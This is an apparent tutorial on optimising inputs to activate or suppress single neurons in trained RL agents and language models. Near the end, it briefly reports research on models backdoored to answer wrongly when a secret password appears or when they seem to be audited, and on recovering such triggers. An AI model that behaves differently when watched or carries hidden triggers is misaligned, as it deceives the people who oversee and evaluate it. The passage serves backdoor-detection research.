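# Optimising inputs to activate or suppress a single hidden neuron in a trained agent

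## What it means to activate or suppress one neuron of a fixed agent

Reinforcement learning adjusts a neural network's weights so that behaviour that scores well in an environment becomes more frequent. The trained network, called an agent, takes in observations and outputs actions. In between, it computes many intermediate numbers, the activations of its hidden neurons, and nobody assigned their roles in advance. One way to study a neuron is to keep the weights fixed after training and search for the input that makes its activation as high or as low as possible. Researchers call the first search activation maximisation and the second activation minimisation.

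Researchers developed the technique on networks that process still images, where it produces a picture. An agent acts over time, so the search may instead produce a stretch of play. This makes it less obvious what counts as an input, what counts as a low value, and what a successful search implies about behaviour.

### The agent and its game

At each timestep $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and passes it through its layers to the outputs. Many agents have two outputs, a policy that gives a probability for each available action and a value that estimates the reward the agent will collect from then on. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2019) uses a fairly typical layout for simulated robot arms that reach for a target: two convolutional layers to process the camera image, a fully connected layer, a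 recurrent layer, and a last layer that feeds both outputs.

The recurrent layer gives the agent a memory, which helps a robot arm, for example, when it blocks its own camera's view of the target. The layer carries a set of numbers, the hidden state, from one timestep to the next, and its new values depend on both the current observation and its previous values. The same image can therefore produce different values depending on what came before it, whereas in an agent without recurrence the current observation alone determines the value of every hidden neuron.

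The running example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced it to measure how well agents play levels they have never seen. It later became the first environment in the Procgen Benchmark, a set of games introduced in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a single coin at the far right, avoiding stationary and moving obstacles that kill it on contact. A level ends when the character dies, when it collects the coin, or after 1,000 timesteps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 timesteps to finish. The program generates each level from a numerical seed, so the supply of levels is practically unlimited.

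A CoinRun agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin, and the reward is always the same size. Its value output can therefore be read as an estimate of the chance of reaching the coin, discounted slightly for delay. Hidden neurons have no such simple interpretation, which is why it is useful to search for inputs that activate or suppress them.

### The formal problem

Write $h_i(x)$ for the value of neuron $i$ when the agent, with its weights fixed, receives the input $x$. Let $X$ be the set of inputs that the search may consider. The two problems are

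$$x^{+} = \arg\max_{x \in X} h_i(x), \qquad x^{-} = \arg\min_{x \in X} h_i(x).$$

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, posed the maximisation in this form, with $X$ as the set of inputs of one fixed length, $\|x\| = \rho$. A survey, *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), compares the procedure to training, except that the optimiser changes the input and the parameters stay frozen. Minimisation only requires changing the sign of the gradient. Hazarika, Li and colleagues (2019), in *NNVA*, both maximised and minimised the output neurons of a network that approximates a computationally intensive simulation of yeast cells. They subtracted a penalty, $\lambda\|x - x'\|^2$, to keep the answer near a known input $x'$. The same mathematics applies to an agent, although their network is not one.

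The inputs that maximise and minimise a neuron depend on the choice of $X$. Take a neuron in the first layer, before any nonlinearity, with value $w \cdot x + b$. If $X has no bounds, scaling up the right input raises the value without limit, which is why *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition* (2016) fixes the input's length at one. With length $\rho$, the maximum is at $\rho w / \|w\|$ and the minimum at $-\rho w / \|w\|$, so the two images are negatives of each other. If $X$ instead contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1, the maximum sets every pixel with a positive weight to 1 and every pixel with a negative weight to 0. For deeper neurons no such formula exists, so one has to search step by step.

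Ideally, $X$ would contain only the observations that CoinRun can produce. The values a neuron takes on those observations form its reachable range. The set of all images with permitted pixel values is far larger, and most of those images are coloured static. Suppose a neuron reaches 0.95 on some patch of static but never exceeds 0.3 in any real level. The network does compute 0.95 for that input, but this value has little to do with how the agent plays.

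### One frame, several frames, a whole rollout

A still image of CoinRun doesn't show the character's speed, which the agent needs. Cobbe and colleagues describe three ways to fix this, each of which changes what $x$ is.

Their preferred remedy is to paint two small squares into the corner of the image, shaded according to horizontal and vertical velocity. One frame is then enough, and $x$ is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. The search can repaint the speed squares along with everything else, so it can return a frame in which the character stands on solid ground while the squares indicate a fast fall.

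Another remedy is to give the agent the last few frames together. *An Atari Model Zoo* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) uses Atari agents that observe the four latest frames, in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. The search adjusts all 28,224 pixel values at once. The resulting input can show motion, which a single frame cannot, but its four frames may form a sequence that no series of moves would produce.

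The remaining remedy is recurrence, which makes the neuron's value depend on the hidden state from the previous timestep as well as the current frame. We can copy that hidden state from a moment of real play and optimise only the current frame, in which case the answer holds for that particular past. Or we can optimise the past as well, so that $x$ becomes a rollout, which is a sequence of observations, actions and internal states.

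Rollouts add another difficulty because the agent's actions affect what it observes next. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft article about a CoinRun agent, illustrates this with a light switch. An agent that presses the switch causes its own visual neurons to fire a moment later. The effect passes through the room, since no connection inside the network runs from the action to those neurons. A search that treats twenty CoinRun frames as 245,760 numbers it can change independently ignores this dependence, so it may make a buzzsaw appear and vanish regardless of what the character does. The draft proposes training an environment simulator, a differentiable stand-in for the game, and putting the frozen agent inside it. The search then adjusts a short list of numbers from which the simulator and agent generate the whole rollout.

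This is a much tighter constraint, and it applies to the agent's behaviour as well as the pixels. If a neuron responds only when the character is about to land in a chasm, the search must find a situation in which this agent, playing normally, heads for the chasm. A competent agent may almost never do so. High activations would then be hard to reach because of the agent's skill, even if the neuron's sensitivity to chasms is ordinary.

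Over a rollout the neuron has many values, one per timestep, so the target needs a definition too. It can be the value at a chosen timestep, $h_{i,t^*}$, or an average over a window $W$ of timesteps,

$$\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{t \in W} h_{i,t}.$$

Activation at a single timestep and average activation can rank rollouts in opposite orders. For example, a neuron might reach 0.9 once and stay at 0 for the other nine timesteps of one rollout, but hold steady at 0.5 for all ten timesteps of another. The first rollout scores higher at the timestep of the spike (0.9 against 0.5) but lower on average (0.09 against 0.5). Targeting a single timestep suits a neuron that marks a brief event, such as the moment of take-off, while a neuron that tracks a lasting condition is easier to recognise from the average.

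The same choice arises across space. A convolutional layer applies each filter at every position of the image, and the filter's outputs form a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on image classifiers, lists the neuron at a single position and the whole channel as separate targets. Dai and colleagues maximised the mean over a channel, so the resulting picture is, strictly speaking, optimised for many neurons that share the same weights.

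### What "suppress" means

Raising a neuron's activation is a fairly clear idea, but what it means to lower it depends on the neuron's activation function. A neuron first computes its pre-activation, $z$, which is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The activation function then turns $z$ into the value that the neuron passes on. Erhan and colleagues maximised $z$ itself. Although the choice between $z$ and the output can matter a great deal for minimisation, it rarely matters for maximisation, because common activation functions never decrease, so an input that gives the highest $z$ also gives the highest output.

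The most common activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), outputs $\max(0, z)$, so every input with $z \le 0$ yields exactly 0. For a neuron that responds to buzzsaws, those inputs could include an empty corridor, a coin, a wall and a screen of static, all of which minimise the output equally well. According to *Logical Neural Networks* (2020), the output above zero expresses how strongly a feature is present, while below zero it makes only "a uniform statement about the absence" of the feature. A search that minimises the output returns whichever zero-output input it reaches first, often its starting point, because the gradient vanishes wherever $z$ is negative. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) notes that a ReLU neuron whose pre-activation is negative on every possible input has no gradient anywhere. A gradient search on its output therefore cannot increase it either.

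Minimising $z$ avoids the floor at zero. It usually has a definite solution, the pattern that makes $z$ lowest, which may be informative about the weights that feed the neuron. In the networks of *Hidden not Deleted*, scores that a ReLU had clipped to zero could still carry useful information, and shifting the constant term recovered it. But in an unmodified agent, the later layers receive 0 from this neuron whether $z$ is −0.1 or −50, so lowering $z$ further below zero does not change what the neuron passes on.

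Other neurons, such as those that use tanh, have two meaningful extremes. Tanh maps $z$ to a value between −1 and 1 and always increases with $z$, so the input that gives the lowest $z$ also gives the lowest output. If a later neuron multiplies this output by a weight of 2, it receives nearly +2 at the top of the range, 0 in the middle, and nearly −2 at the bottom, so the two extremes affect it equally strongly in opposite directions. For instance, a tanh neuron could output nearly 1 before a jump and nearly −1 before a drop, and the two optimised samples would then each show half of what it does.

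Bounded neurons are fairly common in agents. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025), researchers replaced the ReLUs of an agent on a simulated walking task with tanh and with the sigmoid, whose values lie between 0 and 1. More often, the bounded neurons are in the agent's memory layer. The robot-arm agents of Dai and colleagues have a recurrent layer that is an LSTM (long short-term memory), whose hidden state lies between −1 and 1, while the layers before it use ReLUs. So suppressing a neuron can mean different things in two layers of the same agent.

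A tanh neuron's minimum is not always meaningful. The neuron may rest at −0.9 through most of the game and rise only for coins, in which case its minimum is about as uninformative as a ReLU's floor. Checking its values in ordinary play shows whether this is the case. The minimum of the value output is easier to interpret, because that output is trained to estimate future reward, so a low value means the agent expects little. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019), researchers searched for scenes in which a driving agent expected little future reward, and obtained scenes with other cars, traffic lights and intersections.

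### Driving a neuron, setting it, and removing it

Everything above is about changing a neuron's activation through the input. The researcher changes $x$ and the agent computes everything else as usual, so the activations of most other neurons will change too.

An intervention leaves the input unchanged. The researcher lets the agent compute up to neuron $i$, overwrites that neuron's value with a chosen number $c$, and lets the computation continue. Any change in the outputs at that timestep must then come from that neuron. This does not hold for later timesteps in a running game, because a different action leads to different observations. The chosen value can be one that no input could produce.

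Ablation removes a neuron's contribution. Dai and colleagues describe the usual reasoning, which treats a large drop in the agent's performance after removing a unit as a sign that the unit matters by itself. A small drop is harder to interpret because another unit may do the same work, and there are soon too many pairs and larger groups to test them all. Removal can mean setting the neuron's output to zero, which is natural for a ReLU neuron that is usually inactive. For a recurrent layer, Dai and colleagues recommend holding the hidden state at its average from normal operation. Later layers may depend on a constant offset, so suddenly setting the state to zero would give them inputs they never received in training, and the resulting damage would look like evidence of the neuron's importance.

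The word "clamp" can blur these distinctions. Erhan and colleagues found inputs by clamping a unit to 1 in a deep belief network, which can run backwards from its hidden units to generate images, and collecting the images it generated. An ordinary agent cannot run backwards in this way, so clamping one of its neurons affects only what comes after.

An input that activates a neuron can also change the agent's behaviour without the neuron causing that change. Suppose an agent's score for jumping is $a h_1 + 3 h_2$, and a buzzsaw just ahead raises both neurons from 0 to 1. A search that maximises $h_1$ will probably return a frame with a buzzsaw, and the agent will probably jump on that frame, even if $a = 0$ and $h_1$ has no influence on jumping. The search shows only that the input controls $h_1$. To test whether $h_1$ controls jumping, one could set it to 1 on an empty stretch of floor and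 measure the change in the score, which would be $a$.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a neuron matters in real play because setting it by hand changes what the agent does. Let $a = 10$, and suppose no frame that CoinRun can produce takes $h_1$ above 0.02. Setting the neuron to 1 makes the agent jump when there is nothing to jump over, but in real play the neuron never adds more than 0.2 to the score. A neuron matters to behaviour in the game only if real inputs can change its activation and that change affects what the agent does. Each condition needs its own evidence.

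There are three competing views of how much an optimised sample reveals about a neuron. The first is that the sample shows what the neuron detects, because optimisation, in the words of *Feature Visualization*, separates the causes of a response "from things that merely correlate with the causes". The second is that meaning lies in groups of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated features (mixed selectivity). On this view, a sample optimised for one neuron may be a jumble even when the search has worked perfectly. The third is that only changing a neuron directly, with the input held fixed, can show its role, because any input that drives one neuron also drives many others.

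## How an input is optimised for a chosen neuron

Different search methods can return very different inputs for the same neuron. The oldest method adjusts the pixels of an image directly. In trained agents, this has produced recognisable patterns for early layers but mostly unreadable images for the outputs, so some researchers train an image generator and adjust its latent vector instead of the pixels.

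### Gradient ascent on pixels

Erhan and colleagues introduced the method on networks they had trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images. They filled an image with random values between 0 and 1 and computed the gradient of one unit's pre-activation with respect to the image. For each pixel, the gradient gives the rate at which the pre-activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. They moved the whole image a small distance along the gradient and rescaled it to the average norm of the images in the dataset. They repeated these two steps, with a new gradient each time, until the pre-activation had almost stopped rising.

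For example, suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with values between 0 and 1, and a neuron's value is $h = 3x_1 - 4x_2$. The gradient is $(3, -4)$ everywhere and has length 5, so a step of length 0.1 changes the pixels by $(0.06, -0.08)$. Starting from $(0.5, 0.5)$, where the neuron's value is −0.5, the first step leads to $(0.56, 0.42)$ and a value of 0. On the seventh step the second pixel would fall below 0, so the search clips it to 0. On the ninth step it clips the first pixel to 1. The search ends at $(1, 0)$ with a value of 3, the highest this neuron can reach. Subtracting each step instead of adding it leads to $(0, 1)$ and the minimum, −4.

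In a deep network the gradient changes from one image to the next, so the search must recompute it after every step. The search can end at a local maximum, an image that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran searches from nine random starting images and kept the result with the highest activation. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and to similar values. Their images were small, though, at most 28 by 28 pixels, and searches over text, described below, can end at very different values depending on where they begin.

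### A worked algorithm for robot agents

Dai and colleagues applied the method to their robot-arm agents, which receive a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels. They cut the network off at the layer of interest, filled an image with uniform noise, and ran this loop 20 times:

1. Rescale the image by a random factor.
2. Shift it by a random amount.
3. Blur it.
4. Compute the mean activation $L$ of the chosen channel, and the gradient of $L$ with respect to the image.
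5. Divide the gradient by its length, multiply it by 0.1, and add it to the image.
6. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.

If $x$ is the image after the blur, steps 4 to 6 amount to

$$x \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\left(x + 0.1\,\frac{\nabla_x L}{\|\nabla_x L\|_2}\right).$$

To minimise the activation, one replaces the plus sign with a minus sign and leaves the rest of the loop alone.

Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same size. Otherwise the input would overshoot for a neuron with steep gradients and hardly change in 20 steps for one with shallow gradients. The division is undefined only where the gradient is exactly zero, as it is for the output of a ReLU neuron that is off.

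With these settings, the gradient can change the image surprisingly little. Its twenty steps of length 0.1 add up to a length of at most 2, or about 0.018 per number if spread evenly over the image's 12,288 numbers. That is far too little to cancel the random starting values, so the repeated blurring must remove most of the initial noise. The gradient adds a faint pattern, or a stronger one if it concentrates on a few pixels.

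For the first convolutional layer, Dai and colleagues obtained edge patterns. In agents trained with randomised colours and textures, the second-layer images showed shapes resembling the red target ball, with a blue-green surround. The images for the value and policy outputs had some large-scale structure but were mostly uninterpretable. For those outputs, the researchers also set the joint-sensor readings and the hidden state to zero, so the images depend on a combination of body position and memory that the agent may never encounter in operation.

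### What the regularisers prevent

Steps 1 to 3 are regularisers, which push the search away from unnatural images. *Feature Visualization* reports that without them, the result is mostly fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly. Part of the cause is that many convolutional layers move their filters several pixels at a time, so some pixels fall under more filter positions than others and the gradient has a checkerboard pattern.

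Blurring suppresses this noise because it weakens fine detail much more than broad shapes. It also weakens real fine detail, such as sharp edges, which can matter in a game. The ball in Pong covers only a few pixels, so a search that blurs the image 20 times is poorly suited to a neuron that responds to the ball.

Random shifts and rescaling prevent the search from settling on a pattern that works only at one exact position or size. Over many steps the search approximately maximises the average

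$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[h_i(\tau(x))\right],$$

where $\tau$ is a random shift and rescaling. A pattern does well on this average only if the neuron still responds after the pattern has moved slightly. That is reasonable for an edge or a ball, which can appear anywhere. It is less reasonable for the squares that show velocity in CoinRun, which have a fixed place in the corner of the frame. Shifting the image moves them out of that place, so the regulariser could hide a neuron's real sensitivity to speed.

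Dai and colleagues found that blurring combined with random shifts and rescaling worked best for their agents, although some of the checkerboard noise remained. Another remedy in *Feature Visualization* is to adjust the strengths of the image's spatial frequencies, scaled to equal energy, instead of adjusting individual pixels. This leaves the maxima where they are but makes the search likely to end at a different one, with less fine noise. Later work on better constraints for image classifiers includes *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, by Fel, Boissin and colleagues.

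None of this guarantees variety, since each run returns one image and a neuron may respond to several kinds. In *Diverse feature visualizations*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) optimised a batch of images together, favouring images that strongly activate the neuron and differ from each other as much as possible.

### Why a generator replaces the pixels

Blurs and shifts contain no information about the game, so a pixel search that uses them can still produce images unlike any real frame. In *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Christian Rupprecht, Cyril Ibrahim and Christopher Pal ran pixel searches on a deep Q-network (DQN), an agent that outputs a Q-value, or estimated future reward, for each action. They tried blurring, random shifts, rotations, rescaling, cropping and a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. Every version gave images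 that raised the target but looked nothing like a frame of the game.

They concluded that the features an agent learns are not complex enough for a pixel search to reconstruct a meaningful scene. That is plausible, because an agent needs to learn only what affects its reward, so its weights need not encode the rest of the screen. But their comparison concerned the agent's outputs. The ball-like patterns that Dai and colleagues found in a second layer suggest that a pixel search can still recover a small, local pattern, even though it fails to reconstruct a whole scene.

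A generator supplies the missing information about scenes. It turns a latent vector $u$ into an image $s = g(u)$, and the search adjusts $u$ using the chain rule:

$$\nabla_u h_i(g(u)) = J_g(u)^{\top}\,\nabla_s h_i(s).$$

Here $\nabla_s h_i$ is the same pixel gradient as before, and the matrix $J_g(u)$ contains the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent number. Multiplying by $J_g^{\top}$ discards any part of the pixel gradient that the generator cannot produce by changing the latent numbers. For example, a faint checkerboard that would excite the neuron has no effect on the search if no latent number adds a checkerboard. When one latent number moves an enemy to the left, all of the enemy's pixels change together.

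### Training the generator

Rupprecht and colleagues' generator is a variant of the variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. The encoder $f$ takes a frame $s$ and outputs the means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$ of a Gaussian distribution over latent vectors of 100 numbers. The decoder $g$ uses random noise $z$ to draw a vector from that distribution and rebuilds the frame from it. The researchers trained both networks on 10,000 frames collected while the agent played, taking a random action one time in ten. Training took about four hours on one graphics card.

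The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}_p(s) + \eta\,\mathcal{L}_a(s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(s), \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big),$$

with $\eta = 10^{-3}$ and $\lambda = 10^{-4}$. The term $\mathcal{L}_p$ measures how far the rebuilt frame $\hat{s}$ is from the original, and it gives more weight to pixels that affect the agent's decision. Written out over pixels $j$, it is

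$$\mathcal{L}_p(s) = \sum_j w_j\,(\hat{s}_j - s_j)^2, \qquad w_j = \frac{|\nabla\pi(s)_j|}{\sum_k |\nabla\pi(s)_k|}.$$

The weights come from a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the policy $\pi$. They matter because an ordinary autoencoder, which weights all pixels equally, can erase small objects with little effect on its loss. For example, if the ball covers 4 of the 7,056 pixels in an 84 by 84 frame, equal weighting gives it less than 0.06% of the total weight. A saliency map could raise that share to 50%.

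The term $\mathcal{L}_a(s) = \|A(s) - A(\hat{s})\|_2^2$ compares the agent's outputs $A$ on the original frame $s$ and its reconstruction $\hat{s}$. It penalises reconstructions that look right to a person but change the agent's response. The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution is from a standard Gaussian. Keeping this distance small helps random Gaussian vectors decode to plausible frames, so the later search can start from one of these vectors.

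To test the generator, Rupprecht and colleagues had agents play while receiving only reconstructed frames. The scores are averages over 20 runs.

| What the agent sees | Pong | Q\*bert | Atlantis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original frames | 14 | 64 | 108 |
| Frames from a plain autoencoder | −8 | 26 | 95 |
| Frames from weighted reconstruction only | 4 | 28 | 98 |
| Frames from the full method | 14 | 31 | 109 |

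In Pong, the plain autoencoder leaves the ball out of its reconstructed frames, so the agent loses the game. Adding the saliency weights recovers part of the score, and adding the comparison of outputs recovers the rest. In Q\*bert, even the full method reaches less than half of the original score, so the reconstructed frames lack something the agent uses. If a neuron's best input depends on that missing detail, a search through this generator cannot find it.

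### Searching the latent space

Once the generator is ready, its weights stay fixed too. The search adjusts a Gaussian distribution in latent space, $x = (\mu, \sigma)$, so in this part $x$ no longer stands for the image. Gradient descent lowers the energy

$$E(x) = T\big(\pi(g(x, z))\big) + \alpha R(x), \qquad R(x) = \mathrm{KL}\big(x, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The target function $T$ expresses what the researcher is looking for. The regulariser $R$ keeps the search among latent vectors like those the decoder handled in training. For a Gaussian with independent components it equals

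$$R(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right),$$

which is 0 when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Moving a single mean to 3 raises it by 4.5. The constant $\alpha$ sets how much of this penalty the search will accept in exchange for a better target value.

To find frames in which a DQN strongly favours moving left, one sets $T$ to minus the Q-value of that action. To find frames in which every action has poor prospects, one lowers a smooth version of the largest Q-value,

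$$T^{-}(q) = \frac{\sum_i q_i e^{\beta q_i}}{\sum_k e^{\beta q_k}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ brings the result closer to the true maximum. Rupprecht and colleagues also looked for frames in which even the worst action had good prospects, and for frames with a wide gap between the best and worst actions.

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that must surface for air, the researchers maximised the Q-value of each action in turn. Many of the resulting frames showed an almost empty oxygen meter for every action, even though "up" is the only one that makes sense when oxygen is that low. The researchers suspected that the agent had not learnt to surface when its oxygen ran low. When they watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation, and less often from collisions. They acknowledge that someone could have found this flaw in the 10,000 training frames, but looking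 at a handful of samples was much quicker.

The researchers also trained agents in a driving simulator. One agent's samples for braking contained cars and people, as expected, but also empty roads, which exposed a habit of braking for no reason. A different agent learnt to drive among pedestrians who crossed only when it was safe. When the researchers searched for frames in which this agent expected little future reward, none of the samples showed the car about to hit a person. When they moved the agent to a version of the simulator where pedestrians looked at their phones and stepped into the road, it ran over pedestrians.

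That test confirmed the flaw by showing how the agent behaved in the second simulator. The samples alone could not have established it. If the generator learnt from the same careful pedestrians, it would have had few or no examples of a person in front of a moving car, so such frames could be missing from the samples even if the agent did assign them a low value.

### What the generator adds to the picture

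The generator does more than copy its training frames. Rupprecht and colleagues compared each sample with the most similar training frame and counted a pixel as different if its value differed by at least 25%. By this measure, 73% of samples differed from their closest match in more than a fifth of their pixels. This shows that the generated frames are new, but not that the game could produce them.

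The search produced reasonable-looking images even for Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the DQN failed to learn a meaningful policy. The realism of a sample therefore comes largely from the generator and is not evidence that the agent has learnt anything about the scene. *Feature Visualization* notes more generally that with a learned generator it may be unclear which parts of an image come from the network under study.

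Generators can also produce invalid scenes. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to alter an Atari frame until the agent would choose a different action. A GAN's generator learns to produce data that a second network cannot distinguish from real examples. In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the agent's choice changes from right to left, but Ms. Pac-Man is missing from the altered frame.

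### Aiming the search at a hidden neuron

All the targets of Rupprecht and colleagues are values that the agent outputs, such as Q-values. None of them is a hidden neuron. To target one, we run the agent only as far as neuron $i$ and replace the target term:

$$E_i^{+}(x) = -h_i(g(x, z)) + \alpha R(x), \qquad E_i^{-}(x) = h_i(g(x, z)) + \alpha R(x).$$

Lowering $E_i^{+}$ raises the neuron's activation, and lowering $E_i^{-}$ reduces it. The decoder and regulariser can stay the same. If the agent has memory, the search must also supply a hidden state or generate a whole rollout, as in the CoinRun experiment.

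A value of $\alpha$ that suits Q-values may keep the search from moving at all when the target is a tanh neuron, because the neuron's activation can rise by at most 2 in total, while Q-values can cover a much larger range. The loss term $\mathcal{L}_a$ also gives weaker protection than it did for Q-values, because it makes reconstructed frames produce the right outputs but doesn't constrain the neurons in between. A hidden neuron might take quite different values on a frame and on its reconstruction without changing the output. Adding $(h_i(s) - h_i(\hat{s}))^2$ to the training loss would address this, but the generator would then have to be adapted to each neuron or layer of interest.

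Mishra, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *GAN-based Generation and Automatic Selection of Explanations for Neural Networks*, present a method whose target can be any differentiable function of a network's activations, including the value of one neuron. Their GAN learns from data alone, so the same generator works for every neuron, and for other networks that take the same kind of input. The search maximises the target plus $\lambda \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability density of the latent vector $z$. For a standard Gaussian, the added term amounts to a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$.

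The method was tested on the final neuron of a network that detects singing in clips of music, because the results for that neuron were easy to check. The neuron's value passes through a sigmoid, and within a few steps the output was close to 0 or 1, where the gradient vanishes. Optimising the value before the sigmoid solved the problem.

They also had to choose how strongly to optimise the input. They tested 27 combinations of step size, number of steps and $\lambda$, generated 50 clips with each, and compared the resulting activations with those of the 50 real clips that activated the neuron most. They chose the combination whose activations were closest to those of the real clips in mean and variance. The worst combination produced activations of up to 78 and sound energies about ten times those of real recordings. The same comparison would be useful for an agent, since it sets the strength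 of the search using activations the neuron reaches on real observations. However, it would also discard a correct but unusual input whose activation is higher than any in the recordings.

### Ranking recorded observations

One can also find inputs without optimisation, by running the agent on many levels, recording each observation with the neuron's value, and sorting the observations by that value. Observations at the top of the list activate the neuron, and those at the bottom suppress it. All of them are possible inputs because the game produced them. The same recordings can be used for every neuron in the agent.

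Before turning to gradients, Erhan and colleagues considered collecting the existing inputs that activate a neuron most. They saw no clear rule for how many examples to keep or how to work out what the examples have in common, and it can be hard to tell which part of an input causes the activation. With agents, consecutive frames are also almost identical, so the top twenty examples may all come from the same second of play unless one keeps only the frame with the highest activation from each level.

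The more serious weakness of recorded examples is that they cannot show which of two things a neuron responds to if the two always appear together. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right of the level, so a neuron that responds to the coin and one that responds to the end of the level could have the same top-ranked frames. A pixel search can produce a coin without the end of the level, but a generator trained on CoinRun frames may not be able to, because it learns the same association from those frames.

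Unlike a single optimised image, recordings show what activates a neuron to every degree, including moderately, as *Feature Visualization* points out. They can also be used to check an optimised sample. Rupprecht and colleagues took a generated Seaquest frame and retrieved the training frame with the closest target value. The submarine was in a similar situation in both frames, but its enemies were in different places.

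### Searching without gradients

Gradient methods need every step from the search variables to the neuron to be differentiable. An ordinary game program is not differentiable, so gradients cannot be used to rearrange a CoinRun level to excite a neuron. Trial-and-error methods such as evolutionary search still work. An evolutionary search starts with a set of levels, lets the agent play each one, and records the neuron's highest value. It keeps the levels with the highest recorded values, makes small random changes to them, and repeats.

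The result is a real level played by the real agent, so the activation it produces is within the neuron's reachable range. Each candidate requires a full episode of play. The changes must also be made to the level's layout, because altering its numerical seed by one would usually give an unrelated level, and the search would be no better than sampling levels at random. Ruderman (2019) studied agents' worst-case behaviour in *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*. Replacing the measure of behaviour with a neuron's activation would turn a worst-case search over levels into activation maximisation.

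### Searching over text

Language models show how gradients and trial and error can work together. Their inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so there is no such thing as a slight change to an input. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, use the gradient to suggest replacements and then run the model to test them. Their algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), maximises

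$$f(t) - \lambda\,C(t),$$

where $f(t)$ is the neuron's activation on the text $t$ and $C(t)$ is the text's average cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is low when a language model assigns high probability to each successive token, so it serves as a rough measure of fluency.

EPO optimises eight 12-token prompts at once, each with its own $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10. At each iteration, it uses the gradient to shortlist 512 tokens for every position. It makes 32 variants of each prompt by swapping one token, runs the model on all 256 variants, and keeps the best one for each $\lambda$. The full 300 iterations take about 200 seconds on one graphics card and produce prompts ranging from fairly natural text to gibberish that activates the neuron more strongly.

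One neuron in the tenth layer of the language model Pythia-12B responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search found that the misspelling "exmaple" also activates it, and that combinations such as "ie for example" activate it especially strongly. Nearly all the prompts that produced an activation above 5 involved examples, but many unrelated prompts activated the neuron more weakly, which the strongest activations alone would not show.

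In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could badly underestimate the neuron's range. One reason for this variation is that EPO swaps one token at a time. If a word consists of two tokens, replacing either one alone may ruin the text, even though replacing both would improve it.

Thompson and colleagues also compared their prompts with recorded text. For the "example" neuron, at a typical level of fluency, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens. For randomly chosen directions, EPO reached higher activations when any text was allowed, but the best examples from 100 million recorded tokens did slightly better when the text had to be reasonably ordinary. Much of the gain from optimisation can therefore come from unusual inputs.

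*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison on 205 directions in two families of language models. The directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into many directions, each ideally corresponding to one concept. Within a set range of fluency, EPO exceeded the best recorded example for 95.1% of the directions. The language model GPT-4o, which received recorded examples and a description of the direction but no gradient, did so for 17.3%.

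The search did much worse when the researchers targeted an output. They trained models to give wrong answers whenever a secret password appeared, then used EPO to raise the probability of wrong answers. It recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of attempts and never recovered a longer one. Getting part of a password right does not raise the probability of wrong answers, so the search has nothing to guide it towards the rest. Another model gave wrong answers when the text suggested that someone was auditing it. For this model, the researchers targeted an internal direction that separated such texts from others, and the resulting prompts produced the wrong answers almost every time. They needed examples of the trigger to find that direction, but the result suggests that an internal target can be easier to optimise than the behaviour that depends on it.

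### Diffusion models as generators

Graham and colleagues also improved EPO with a diffusion model, a generator that learns to restore corrupted data. Every 15 iterations, they keep the quarter of the tokens that contribute most to the activation and a random selection of the others. The diffusion model fills in the rest with more fluent text, and the gradient search resumes from there. This version reached a higher activation than standard EPO on 60% of the directions and a lower activation on 37%.

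In reinforcement learning, diffusion models can already generate much of what a search over an agent's inputs would need. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes their use for generating actions, sequences of actions and future trajectories. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), many studies have trained them on demonstrations and then generated trajectories with high reward. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a diffusion model to approximate the trajectories that a given policy produces, then uses the model's output to improve that policy. To target a neuron instead of reward, one would keep the agent fixed, train the diffusion model on the agent's play, and steer it towards trajectories with a high $h_i$.

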